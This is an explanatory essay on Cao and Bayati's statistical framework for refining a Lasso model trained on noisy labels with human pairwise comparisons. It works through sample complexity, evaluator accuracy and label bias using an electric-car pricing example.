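# When human comparisons improve a model trained on very noisy labels

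## The question: noisy answers first, human comparisons second

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that each pair an input with a *label*, a target answer supplied by a person or a record. A label might be the price a buyer would pay for a car, or a reply that someone writes to show a chatbot what good replies look like. Labels contain errors, and if the errors are large and the examples few, the program learns a poor model. Its developers can then pay for more labels, or they can ask people which of two candidate outputs is better. This judgement is a *comparison*, and the person or model that makes it is the *evaluator*.

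Comparisons are now a routine part of training language models, but the theory is less developed than the practice. In *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, Cao and Bayati (2024) study a version of the problem simple enough to answer with proofs. They train a model on noisy labels, refine it with human comparisons, and ask whether collecting the same number of labels instead would have improved the model more.

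The first version of their paper, from March 2024, called this two-stage method "SFT+HC" (supervised fine-tuning plus human comparison). The current version calls it "SL+LHF" (supervised learning plus learning from human feedback) and adds experiments in which language models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) act as the evaluator. The paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal. *Mohsen Bayati’s Curriculum Vitae*, whose latest dated journal entry is from November 2025, lists it under submitted and working papers.

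### The electric-car example

In Cao and Bayati's example, a manufacturer wants to know what consumers would pay for an electric vehicle. The car has about fifty attributes that might affect the answer (battery range, charging speed, safety rating and so on), but only five to eight of them carry real signal. The labels come from surveys or sales records, and both are noisy. Survey respondents round to $40,000 or $45,000, and their answers drift towards prices they saw recently (anchoring). Some misread "300-mile range" and price a different car. In sales records, a promotion, a financing deal or a trade-in changes the sum on the invoice without changing the car.

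Next, the manufacturer describes one configuration to a manager: 300 miles of range, a 25-minute charge, mid-tier, five safety stars. One candidate model predicts that buyers would pay $52,000 for it, another predicts $41,000, and the manager picks the more plausible prediction. Because the manager doesn't have to give a number, rounding and anchoring no longer affect the answer. The better prediction is easy to pick when the two are $11,000 apart, but if they were $46,000 and $44,000, the manager's choice would be close to random. Some error remains in either case, since a manager who misreads the range misreads it for both candidates.

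The manufacturer learns very little from a single comparison. If the manager correctly picks $41,000 as closer to the truth, the manufacturer learns only that the true figure is below the midpoint, $46,500. A survey answer of "$43,000" looks far more informative. Comparisons are worthwhile only if survey answers are so unreliable that a dependable "lower" is worth more, or at least costs less for the same progress.

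The example changes both the task and who does it, since buyers supply the labels and a manager supplies the comparisons. If the second stage does better, the reason may be that choosing is easier than pricing, or that the manager knows the market better than buyers know their own preferences. We can't tell which from the example. It also assumes that the manager's sense of what is plausible is correct on average. In Cao and Bayati's mathematics, the evaluator's mistakes are random, and the true model always has the highest underlying appeal. A real manager who overrates battery range would consistently steer the model to the wrong place.

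### Noise, precision and a narrow sense of "alignment"

The model behind the example is short:

$$Y = h(X) + \text{noise}.$$

$X$ is the description of a car, $Y$ is the label, and $h$ is the true relation between the two. In this example, $h$ is a weighted sum, with a fixed dollar amount for each mile of range, another for each safety star, and so on. These weights are the model's parameters, and $\theta^*$ is the list of their true values. The noise has mean zero, so errors above and below the true value cancel over many labels. Its standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how far a typical label strays from the true value, and Cao and Bayati allow it to be very large.

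The zero-mean assumption favours labels, and the car example fits it only loosely. Cao and Bayati describe the errors in that example as "roughly" zero-mean, but promotions only lower sale prices. If every car sold for $2,000 less than buyers would have paid, the damage would be mild, because the model would estimate all prices too low but still weight the attributes correctly. But if dealers discounted long-range cars more heavily than others, the weight on range would be too small, and a million more sales records would not correct it.

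Within this model, "alignment" has a precise meaning. A procedure that outputs an estimate $\hat\theta$ solves the alignment problem if

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The *precision* $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the developers will accept, and the *failure probability* $\delta$ is the largest chance they will accept of exceeding that error. With $\delta = 0.05$, the estimate must be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least 95%. *Sample complexity* is the number of labels and comparisons a procedure uses to meet this requirement.

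The requirement applies to the weights, which is stricter than requiring one good prediction. Two models can predict the same price for one car, one based on its range and the other on its charging speed, but they will then predict different prices for the next car.

This is much narrower than alignment with human values, which is what people who work on AI safety usually mean by the word. Cao and Bayati's motivating case is a demand model in which the weight on price comes out positive, as though customers bought more when prices went up. An expert can see that this is wrong, and the correction has a right answer to aim at. Questions about values may have no right answer of this kind. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* points to sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding a genuine opinion, construct a preference on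 the spot from context, or interpret the same question differently. It finds these problems most widespread in the value-laden judgements that matter for AI. If an annotator has no settled view about which of two replies is kinder, there is no $\theta^*$ for that annotator's answers to scatter around, so a guarantee of closeness to $\theta^*$ has no meaning.

### How language models are trained, and where the theory departs from it

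The idea of collecting answers first and comparisons second is familiar from chatbots. The standard sequence, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People write demonstrations of good replies, and the language model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and the demonstrations are its labels.
2. People compare replies that the model has generated. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give a reply a score.
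3. The language model then practises against the reward model, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards replies that score well.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way in 2022 to make InstructGPT. In the second step, as *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) recounts, annotators ranked as many as nine replies to the same prompt. Ranking is a quick way to gather comparisons, because an order of four replies contains six pairs and an order of nine contains 36. Pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated, though, and OpenAI's researchers fed all the pairs from one prompt into training together so that the model would overfit less. The correlation also matters when measuring annotation effort by the number of comparisons, because 36 pairs from one ranking hold less information than 36 separate judgements.

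A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), merges the second and third steps. It fits the language model to the recorded comparisons without a separate reward model. Cao and Bayati argue that this makes the sequence simpler but doesn't change its nature, because the formula that DPO fits still contains an implicit reward.

Their own second stage trains no reward model, explicit or implicit. The evaluator sees one input and the predictions two versions of the model make for it, then chooses between them. Each choice immediately updates a probability distribution over the true value, and that distribution determines the next question. In the car example, a manager who has just preferred the lower of two prices would next see a lower pair. The questioning ends when the estimate is precise enough, so deciding when to stop is part of the problem. The aim is to find the true value,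 whereas RLHF, as Cao and Bayati describe it, aims for a high reward and uses comparisons collected in a batch beforehand.

The scale also differs, because the second stage adjusts only a handful of weights, each of which means something to the person judging. Cao and Bayati see their framework as most relevant to models of that kind, and they name pricing coefficients, medical risk scores and estimates of treatment effects. They also sketch a reasonable extension to language models, in which a pretrained network keeps its internal representation of the input and comparisons refine only the parameters on top. But their experiments are on numerical prediction, and a result about six weights in a pricing formula does not automatically apply to a chatbot with billions of parameters. The two procedures share an order of work and a kind of question, but we need evidence from language models to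 know how much else they share.

### Why not just buy more labels?

If label noise has mean zero, averaging enough independent labels will always get close to the truth. For example, if $\sigma$ is $10,000 for one car and the errors follow a bell curve, the average of 385 independent answers falls within $1,000 of the truth 95% of the time. Getting within $500 equally often takes four times as many answers, about 1,540. That is a lot of respondents for one car, but the number needed is finite however large $\sigma$ is.

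It also holds for the whole model. *Pure supervised learning* spends the entire budget on labels. With Lasso, a standard regression method that sets most weights to zero, Cao and Bayati put the number of labels it needs at roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \, s \log d}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants, where $d$ is the number of possible features and $s$ is the number that matter. The number of possible features hardly affects the bill: going from fifty to ten thousand multiplies it by less than two and a half. Noise and precision are what make it expensive. Twice the noise means four times the labels, and so does half the permitted error.

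So comparisons cannot earn their place by reaching an accuracy that labels never could. Under these assumptions they have to be cheaper. (If the noise does not average out, there is a different argument for them, about correcting a bias, and the formula above has no bearing on it.)

Comparisons are not obviously cheaper than labels, because anyone who has a label can turn it into a comparison. Given a survey answer of $43,000 and candidate predictions of $52,000 and $41,000, one picks the nearer candidate. Cao and Bayati use this construction as their benchmark for a poor evaluator. The label can't be recovered from the comparison, since knowing that $41,000 is nearer doesn't reveal that the answer was $43,000. An evaluator who knows only what a noisy label contains therefore provides no more information than that label, and probably less. Comparisons help only if evaluators know something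 the labels lack or judge more consistently because the question is easier. Cao and Bayati expect both. The mathematics assumes that people are more consistent when they choose than when they score, but this has to be tested empirically.

Comparisons also become less useful as the model improves. When two candidates are nearly the same distance from the truth on opposite sides, the evaluator has to answer the same question many times before a preference becomes clear. Comparisons depend on the first stage too, because without it someone would have to work through all fifty weights one by one. The *two-stage method* therefore uses labels to find the few features that matter and only then asks for comparisons.

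Sample complexity counts a label and a comparison as one unit each, though their real prices can differ a great deal. Cao and Bayati consider equal counting conservative because a comparison typically costs less than a label. That seems right for survey answers or written demonstrations. For the car manufacturer, a comparison could easily cost more, since past sales records are already on file and cost almost nothing, while a manager has to be paid for an afternoon of making comparisons. But the manufacturer cannot order more past sales once the records run out, and the next label may then require a new survey or another season of waiting.

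A tighter target precision requires more labels and more comparisons. The number of labels needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ at any noise level, while the number of comparisons depends on how quickly the evaluator's accuracy falls near the truth. Cao and Bayati compare the two in an inequality they call the LNCA condition, short for "label-noise-to-comparison-accuracy".

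## What large zero-mean noise does to supervised learning

Averaging removes zero-mean noise, but slowly. Suppose $n$ people price the same car independently, and each answer misses the true value by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of the $n$ errors has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing that sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. The typical error of the average, its *standard error*, is therefore

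$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so a standard error of } \varepsilon \text{ takes about } n = \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ labels.}$$

With $\sigma$ at $10,000, a hundred answers reduce the standard error to $1,000. (The earlier figure of 385 answers was for a 95% chance of landing within $1,000.) The next hundred reduce it only to about $707, and reaching $100 takes 10,000 answers in total.

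The manufacturer needs weights, though, and a weight is harder to estimate than a price. For one attribute that varies independently of the others, the standard error of its weight is $\sigma/(\tau\sqrt{n})$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the attribute across cars. If range varies by 50 miles and 2,000 people answer, the weight on range has a standard error of about $4.50 a mile. That is precise enough if a mile is worth $60, but if a mile were worth only $5, the estimate would have the wrong sign about one time in eight.

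Noise this large also makes bad models hard to tell from good ones. Two models that differ by $4 a mile typically differ by $200 in their predictions. If one of them is right, the other's mean squared error is larger by $200^2 = 40{,}000$, but noise adds 100 million to both, so the difference is about 0.04% and easy to miss. Cao and Bayati describe this as underspecification, meaning that many sets of weights fit the noisy labels about equally well.

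### How Lasso picks features

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors. Given fifty attributes, it gives all fifty a weight, because fitting a little of the noise always lowers the error slightly. Given more attributes than labels, it can fit the labels perfectly in infinitely many ways. Lasso discourages both by charging for every weight it uses. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - \langle \theta, X_i\rangle\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |\theta_j|,$$

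where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. If the attributes are uncorrelated and share one scale, Lasso simply takes each least-squares weight and moves it towards zero by $\lambda$. Any weight smaller than $\lambda$ becomes exactly zero, so $\lambda$ acts as a bar that each feature has to clear.

To keep out most of the noise, the bar should be about as high as the largest weight estimated for an irrelevant attribute. If every attribute is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, a weight is the number of dollars per standard deviation of the attribute, and the estimated weight of an irrelevant attribute is pure noise with standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Among $d$ such estimates, the largest is around $\sqrt{2\log d}$ standard errors from zero, which is 2.8 for fifty attributes and 4.3 for ten thousand. Noise can also push the estimate of a real weight down, so the smallest real weight,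 $\beta$, should be about twice the height of the bar for its estimate to stay above it. Solving for $n$ gives roughly $8\sigma^2 \log d/\beta^2$ labels.

This is only a rule of thumb, but a theorem that Cao and Bayati adapt from Wainwright has the same form. With enough labels, the first stage, Lasso, selects exactly the right features and estimates every weight to within $\tfrac{3}{4}\beta$ of its true value, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The true weights of these features are all at least $\beta$ in magnitude, so an error of that size can't flip a sign.

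The theorem is no use for deciding how many labels to collect, because its leading term has a constant of 512 even when the attributes are uncorrelated. If the least important attribute that matters is worth $2,000 per standard deviation, the bare rate $\sigma^2\log d/\beta^2$ gives about 100 labels for the car and the rule of thumb gives about 780, while the theorem gives 48,000. The proof covers several bad cases at once, so the theorem is useful only for showing how the number of labels needed grows.

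*Limits on Support Recovery with Probabilistic Models* (2015), which studies what any method could achieve, finds that the number of labels needed grows in the same way as it does for Lasso, quadrupling when the smallest weight is halved. *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by L1 minimization* (2011) gives a broadly similar condition. Lasso finds the right features and their signs in most cases, provided that few enough features matter and their weights are large compared with the noise.

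### Finding features and estimating weights

Labels have two jobs in this model, and the requirements look alike until one puts them side by side.

| Task | Labels needed, leaving out constants | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Find the $s$ features that matter | $\sigma^2 \log d / \beta^2$ | A small true weight |
| Estimate their weights to within $\varepsilon$ | $\sigma^2 s \log d / \varepsilon^2$ | A small permitted error, many features |

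The requirement for estimating the weights is $s(\beta/\varepsilon)^2$ times the requirement for finding the features. With six features ($s$), a smallest weight of $2,000 ($\beta$) and a permitted error of $500 ($\varepsilon$), the ratio is 96. It rises to 2,400 if the manufacturer wants the weights to within $100. The permitted error affects only estimation, which has to bring the combined error of all six weights below $\varepsilon$, because finding a feature only requires telling its weight apart from zero.

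The ratio compares rates whose constants differ, so a constant of 512 could outweigh a ratio of 96. The ratio can also fall below one. If the manufacturer would accept an error larger than $\beta\sqrt{s}$ (about $4,900 here), estimating to that standard takes less data than finding every feature, since a model could leave out a feature and still meet it.

There is also a cheaper way to use labels than the table suggests. Once Lasso has found the six features, the manufacturer can discard the others and fit the six by ordinary least squares. Nobody has to search through fifty candidates any more, so the factor $\log d$ disappears and the requirement falls to about $s\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. That comes to 2,400 labels for a typical error of $500 and 60,000 for $100. By the rule of thumb, the manufacturer needs some 780 labels just to find the features. At $500, then, comparisons could replace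 at most about 1,600 labels, and at $100 they could replace more than 59,000. (What the comparisons themselves cost is a separate matter.)

Finding the relevant features takes a minimum number of labels even when the labels are nearly noiseless, although the formula, read literally, implies that almost none are needed. *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* proves that with independent, normally distributed features, Lasso fails below roughly $2s\log(d-s)$ labels, however small the noise. That minimum is about fifty labels in the car example, so the noise determines how many labels are needed there. In Cao and Bayati's theorem, the minimum is implicit in the assumptions about the data.

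### What the data must look like

*Incoherence* means that a combination of the relevant features can't approximate an irrelevant one too well. Suppose range and charging speed both raise the price, battery weight has no effect of its own, and in standardised units battery weight is about 0.7 times range plus 0.7 times charging speed. Lasso can then replace coefficients of 0.7 on range and 0.7 on charging speed with a coefficient of 1 on battery weight. The predictions hardly change, but the penalty falls from 1.4 to 1, so Lasso selects battery weight instead. Cao and Bayati rule this out by requiring the coefficients in this kind of approximation to sum to less than one for every irrelevant feature. *Sparse recovery with unknown variance* (2011) states the condition geometrically, by limiting how small the angle between any two columns of data can be.

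The *eigenvalue condition* concerns only the relevant features. They must not be near-copies of one another, or the manufacturer can't use the labels to separate their effects. If two relevant attributes have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimated weight is about ten times what it would be without the correlation, so the manufacturer needs about ten times as many labels to compensate.

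Independent, normally distributed features meet this condition with high probability, as Cao and Bayati point out. *Near-ideal model selection by $\ell_1$ minimization* (2008) shows that in typical problems Lasso recovers exactly the right features as long as their weights aren't too small, but it also constructs special examples in which Lasso does badly. The features of real cars aren't independent, since cars with long range also tend to have big batteries and expensive interiors. In a survey, the manufacturer can avoid this correlation by combining attributes at random and asking about cars that nobody sells, but it can't do that with past sales records. So sales records, the cheapest labels, may be the worst ones for finding the right features, even apart from how noisy they are.

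### A missed feature stays missed

Lasso can make two kinds of mistake in selecting features, and the two-stage method can repair only one of them. If Lasso includes a spurious feature, such as paint code, the evaluator's comparisons push its weight towards zero. The manufacturer needs one extra round of comparisons but loses nothing else. If Lasso drops a relevant feature, such as safety rating, both candidate models the manager sees will ignore safety, so choosing between them can't restore it. Cao and Bayati liken this to RLHF, which in their view refines abilities the model already gained from fine-tuning but doesn't create new ones.

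If a weight of size $\beta$ is missing, the model is at least $\beta$ away from the truth, however good the other weights are. The guarantee therefore fails whenever the permitted error is smaller than $\beta$, which is the case where the manufacturer wanted comparisons. The missing weight can also make the other weights wrong. The manager judges the price of a whole car, so if a car has five safety stars, the manager will prefer predictions that include their value. A model without a safety weight can only raise its prediction by giving too much weight to range or charging speed.

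Cao and Bayati advise erring towards keeping too many attributes, using a milder Lasso penalty or an *elastic net*, which adds a small penalty on the squared weights. In the car example, suppose a real attribute's weight is 2.8 standard errors from zero. A threshold of 2.8 standard errors lets in an irrelevant attribute only about once in five attempts, but it misses this real one half the time. With a threshold of 2, the manufacturer gets about two irrelevant attributes every time and keeps the real one in almost 80% of cases. Keeping the real attribute more often is probably worth two extra rounds of comparisons.

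In practice nobody can set the penalty that the theorem prescribes, because it depends on the noise and on the smallest true weight. Developers instead use cross-validation, choosing the penalty whose fitted model best predicts labels held back from the fit. Cao and Bayati acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to a penalty chosen this way.

### The price weight with the wrong sign

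Cao and Bayati simulate a demand model with 1,000 features, of which only two affect demand. One is price, with a true weight of −0.5, and the other has a true weight of 5. Each feature has a standard deviation of 100, and the noise has a standard deviation of 200. They fit the model to 2,000 data points. The estimated price weight is 0.47, positive instead of negative, and the other estimated weight is 5.87.

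These numbers don't fit together. With the printed settings, the standard error of a weight is

$$\frac{200}{100\sqrt{2000}} \approx 0.045,$$

or about 0.063 if the model fits all 1,000 features at once. The price estimate is off by 0.97, which is between 15 and 22 standard errors. Chance doesn't produce errors like that. Nor does the Lasso penalty explain them, because it pulls weights towards zero, and here one weight has crossed zero and the other has grown. (Cao and Bayati don't say which estimator they used for this example.)

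If the features had a standard deviation of 10, the standard error would be between 0.45 and 0.63, and both estimates would be off by about one and a half to two standard errors, which is plausible. Perhaps the features had a variance of 100 and the appendix reports it as a standard deviation, but this is a guess, because noise of 2,000 instead of 200 would have the same effect. In either case, the noise is large enough to give the price weight the wrong sign. With a feature standard deviation of 10, the weight comes out positive in between one in eight and one in five runs, and by the simple formula it would take about 8,700 data points to bring that below 1%.

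The two-stage method does worse in the corrected example. The true price weight is now only 1.1 standard errors from zero, while a Lasso strict enough to keep out 998 irrelevant features has a threshold of about 3.7, so it would almost always drop price. The expert who could immediately spot a positive price weight would then have no price weight to check, and comparisons couldn't add the missing feature. A threshold low enough to keep price half the time would also let in around 260 irrelevant features, each needing its own round of comparisons. Lowering the penalty helps with features that narrowly miss the threshold, but price is too far below it in this example.

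### Errors that do not average out

Everything so far relies on errors that cancel. Suppose instead that every answer is too low by an average of $b$, in addition to its random error. The mean squared error of the average is then

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

and $n$ appears only in the second term. With a scatter of $10,000 and a bias of $2,000, the typical error behaves like this:

| Labels | Typical error without bias | Typical error with a $2,000 bias |
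|---|---|---|
| 25 | $2,000 | $2,828 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $2,236 |
| 400 | $500 | $2,062 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $2,002 |

After the first few hundred labels, the manufacturer gains almost nothing by paying for more. It also becomes more confident in a wrong answer. At 10,000 labels, the usual 95% interval extends less than $200 on either side of an estimate that is $2,000 too low.

Rounding best fits the description among the survey errors that Cao and Bayati call roughly zero-mean. If everyone believed a car was worth exactly $43,000 and rounded to the nearest $5,000, every answer would be $45,000 and the average would be $2,000 too high. But people disagree, and some round down. If their private estimates scatter around the true value by even $2,500, rounding leaves a bias of less than $15. This assumes that people round to the nearest figure and don't all favour a familiar one such as $40,000.

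Anchoring is a different matter. Suppose each answer lies 20% of the way from the car's true value to some price the respondent saw recently:

$$\text{answer} = 0.8 \times \text{true value} + 0.2 \times \text{recent price}.$$

If the recent prices are unrelated to the car in question, they average out to a constant, but the factor of 0.8 still applies to every weight in the model. A mile of range worth $60 appears to be worth $48, however many people answer. The error would have mean zero for every car only if the recent prices matched that car's value on average. Misreading has a similar effect. If one respondent in ten imagines a range unrelated to the one on the page, the weight on range comes out 10% too low. In both cases expensive cars look too cheap and cheap cars too expensive, so the errors can cancel over the whole survey even though the average answer is wrong for nearly every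 car in it.

Suppose now that most people wrongly believe that fast charging ruins a battery within a few years, so they price fast-charging cars low. Whether those prices are wrong depends on what the manufacturer wants to know. If buyers act on the belief in the showroom, the prices correctly reflect what buyers will pay. But if the model is supposed to predict how long batteries last, these people's answers are wrong in the same direction, and asking more people doesn't help.

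A bias of this kind doesn't change the scatter of labels around the fit, so a developer can detect it only by checking some answers against a known truth. Cao and Bayati can do this in an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, because people count dots in pictures and the true counts are known. They estimate $\sigma$ at about 29.7 from how far the answers fall from the true count, so the figure includes any shared tendency to overcount or undercount. If people were 15 dots too low on average, for example, the scatter would be only about 25.6, and averaging more answers would reduce the error from scatter but not the bias. Treating all 29.7 as zero-mean noise would then make labels look better than they are. It might make comparisons look better too, since people who see too few dots will also tend to pick the smaller of two numbers.

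## How accurate a comparison is, and what one comparison is worth

Comparisons contain errors too. A manager who chooses between two predicted prices can pick the worse one, and the chance of this depends on how much better one prediction is and on how well the manager can tell. Cao and Bayati describe this with a *random utility model*. The evaluator has a noisy sense of each candidate's quality,

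$$\text{perceived quality} = -(\text{distance from the truth}) + \text{random error},$$

and picks the candidate that seems better. The *expertise scale* $\gamma$ is the size of the random error, so a smaller $\gamma$ means a more reliable evaluator. If the *quality gap* is the difference between the two candidates' distances from the truth, the evaluator picks the better one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{gap}/\gamma}}.$$

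In the car example, the gap and $\gamma$ are both in dollars. A manager with a $\gamma$ of $5,000 would do this well:

| Quality gap | Gap divided by $\gamma$ | Chance of picking the better candidate |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 50% |
| $500 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| $2,000 | 0.4 | 60% |
| $5,000 | 1 | 73% |
| $7,000 | 1.4 | 80% |
| $10,000 | 2 | 88% |
| $15,000 | 3 | 95% |

Suppose buyers would pay $43,000. The prediction of $52,000 is off by $9,000 and the prediction of $41,000 is off by $2,000, so the errors differ by $7,000 and the manager is right 80% of the time. The predictions of $46,000 and $44,000 are off by $3,000 and $1,000, so the errors differ by $2,000 and the manager is right 60% of the time.

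The formula follows from the shape of the random errors, which Cao and Bayati draw independently for each candidate from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Picking the candidate with the higher quality plus error is equivalent to picking whichever of two random alarm clocks rings first, where a candidate of quality $u$ has a clock with rate $e^{u/\gamma}$. The chance that a clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which simplifies to the formula above.

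Anything that raises or lowers both qualities equally cancels out, so a manager who finds every prediction implausible is no worse at choosing between them. But a wrong belief about the price can make the choice harder. If the manager believes the $43,000 car is worth $46,000, the $52,000 prediction seems $6,000 off and the $41,000 prediction seems $5,000 off. The gap between the two errors shrinks from $7,000 to $1,000, and asking the same manager again won't restore it.

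This formula is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which DPO also fits to recorded comparisons. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) analyse it together with Thurstone's model of 1927, which has normally distributed errors instead. Once the scales match, the two models' probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point, so choosing Gumbel errors makes little difference. Usually, each item in these models has its own unknown score, such as a chess player's skill. But in Cao and Bayati's version, a candidate's quality depends only on its distance from the truth, so every comparison along one line of search helps to locate the same unknown number.

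### Candidates too alike, or both far off

Each question has a midpoint, which is the current guess, and one candidate on each side of it. The distance between the two candidates is the *candidate gap* $\Delta$. If the evaluator prefers the upper candidate, the truth is probably above the midpoint.

When quality is minus the absolute error, the quality gap is

$$\min\{2r, \Delta\},$$

where $r$ is the distance from the midpoint to the truth. If the truth lies outside the two candidates, one of them is closer by the whole of $\Delta$. If it lies between them, one is closer by $2r$. Candidates that are too alike therefore limit accuracy however wrong the current guess is. With a candidate gap of $500, the manager in the table never does better than 52.5%. Widening the gap helps until it reaches $2r$, when one candidate sits exactly on the truth, and after that it makes no difference.

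Real people may find it hard to choose between two absurd answers. If a car is worth $43,000, a manager might dismiss $5,000 and $90,000 equally quickly. To allow for this, Cao and Bayati give an example in which quality levels off. The truth is at 0, and a candidate at $\theta$ has quality

$$u(\theta) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-|\theta|}},$$

which is 0 at the truth and never falls below $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Suppose the midpoint is 1 unit from the truth and $\gamma$ is 0.1:

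| Candidate gap | Quality gap | Chance of picking the better candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.039 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.381 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.222 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.016 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 50% |

The best gap $\Delta$ between candidates is again $2r$, but a wider gap now makes the comparison less useful. If quality were minus the *squared* error, the difference in quality would be $2\Delta r$ and a wider gap would always be better, which seems unrealistic for human evaluators. The best gap therefore depends on how an evaluator's sense of quality falls off with error, and on how far the current guess is from the truth. A developer knows neither in advance, and Cao and Bayati leave $\Delta$ as a setting to tune.

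The developer can also choose which car to show. If two models differ by $4 per mile of range, their predictions differ by $400 for a car with a 100-mile range and by $1,600 for one with a 400-mile range. If both predictions are too high, the manager picks the better model 52% of the time with the first car and 58% with the second. These percentages assume the manager judges both cars equally well, but managers may know less about unusual cars.

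### How quickly accuracy falls near the truth

As the search closes in, the candidates stay $\Delta$ apart, but they become equally wrong in opposite directions. The evaluator's accuracy then falls towards 50%. The *accuracy-decay exponent* $\kappa$ describes how fast. Cao and Bayati assume that, close enough to the truth,

$$\text{quality gap} \ge \lambda\, r^{\kappa}, \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1,$$

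for some positive constant $\lambda$. For small gaps, the evaluator's advantage over chance is about $\text{gap}/(4\gamma)$, so it shrinks no faster than $r^\kappa$. The inequality only sets a floor, and it is easiest to read $\kappa$ as the smallest exponent that works.

Take three managers who are all right 60% of the time when the midpoint is $1,000 from the truth:

| Distance from midpoint to truth | $\kappa = 0$ | $\kappa = 1/2$ | $\kappa = 1$ |
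|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| $100 | 60% | 53.2% | 51% |
| $10 | 60% | 51% | 50.1% |

With $\kappa = 0$, which Cao and Bayati treat as an extreme case, accuracy never approaches 50%, however small the distance. With $\kappa = 1$, a tenfold drop in distance cuts the advantage over chance tenfold. This difference is large in practice, because distinguishing 51% accuracy from chance takes about a hundred times as many answers as distinguishing 60% from chance.

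Cao and Bayati see this fall in accuracy when the judge is a language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two forecasts of how much money crowdfunding projects would raise. It was right 59% of the time when the forecasting model had learned from few labels, and 52% when that model had more labels and the two forecasts were closer to the truth. This is good evidence that accuracy falls, but it doesn't determine $\kappa$, because Cao and Bayati measured accuracy against what the projects actually raised, which includes luck that no judge could foresee.

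They limit $\kappa$ to at most 1 because their benchmark for a poor evaluator, which picks whichever prediction is closer to one survey answer, already achieves 1. This benchmark picks the better prediction whenever the survey answer is on the same side of the midpoint between the two predictions as the true value. If survey errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of $10,000, that happens 54% of the time when the midpoint is $1,000 from the true value and 50.4% of the time when it is $100 away. The advantage over chance shrinks in proportion to the distance, so $\kappa$ is 1. An evaluator who did worse than this near the truth would not be worth asking, since the labels could be used instead.

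That is a sensible reason to exclude values above 1. It isn't a reason to expect values below 1, and there is a simple argument that $\kappa$ should usually be exactly 1. Let $g(z)$ be the quality that a candidate loses by being a distance $z$ from the truth. When the midpoint is a small distance $r$ from the truth, the candidates are at distances $\Delta/2 + r$ and $\Delta/2 - r$, so

$$\text{quality gap} = g\!\left(\tfrac{\Delta}{2}+r\right) - g\!\left(\tfrac{\Delta}{2}-r\right) \approx 2\,g'\!\left(\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right) r.$$

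For a fixed candidate gap, this quality gap is proportional to $r$ whenever $g$ is smooth and still rising at $\Delta/2$. How sharply quality peaks at the truth doesn't matter, because neither candidate is near the peak. For example, if the lost quality is $\sqrt{z}$, the evaluator is extremely sensitive to tiny errors, but the quality gap is about $r/\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ and $\kappa$ is still 1.

The levelling-off example therefore has $\kappa = 1$, and so does squared error. Absolute prediction error, the main example in Cao and Bayati's paper, also has $\kappa = 1$, as their appendix finds, and they call this value the worst case. They fit a $\kappa$ of about 0.33 to people's answers in the dot-counting experiment, but fitting one exponent to near and far questions together can give a value below 1 even if the exponent near the truth is 1. Under absolute error, for example, the quality gap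 stops growing once the truth is no longer between the two candidates.

Two exceptions to the argument are easy to construct, but neither looks practical. One is to shrink the candidate gap during the search. If $\Delta$ is always $2r$, one candidate is always exactly right, and an evaluator who loses quality as $\sqrt{z}$ sees a quality gap of $\sqrt{2r}$, which gives $\kappa = 1/2$. But this requires knowing $r$, and Cao and Bayati keep $\Delta$ fixed throughout a run. (Under absolute error it wouldn't help anyway, because the quality gap would still be $2r$.)

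The other exception is an evaluator with a sharp tolerance. Suppose a manager accepts any prediction within $2,000 of the truth and rejects the rest. If the candidate gap is exactly $4,000, near the truth one candidate falls just within the tolerance and the other just outside it, so the manager can always tell them apart. If the candidate gap is $3,900, both are acceptable and the manager has to guess.

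### What an evaluator would have to know

Now suppose the evaluator has a private estimate of the right price, rather than a sense of quality, and picks the candidate closer to that estimate. The evaluator is right if the estimate falls on the same side of the candidates' midpoint as the right price. If the estimate's errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, and $f$ is their probability density, the advantage over chance near the truth is about $f(0)\,r$. This gives $\kappa = 1$ again, as long as $f(0)$ is finite and not zero. A lower $\kappa$ would require the density of private estimates to be infinite at the right price.

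For example, suppose one manager in five knows the exact price and the other four guess. A randomly chosen manager is then right 60% of the time at any distance, so $\kappa = 0$. But the manufacturer could have asked the managers for a price instead and looked for the figure that keeps recurring, since one answer in five would be exactly right. So this kind of knowledge favours comparisons only if people can recognise a right answer that they couldn't have produced, the way someone can check a finished sudoku without being able to solve it. That doesn't seem to be true of willingness to pay for a car.

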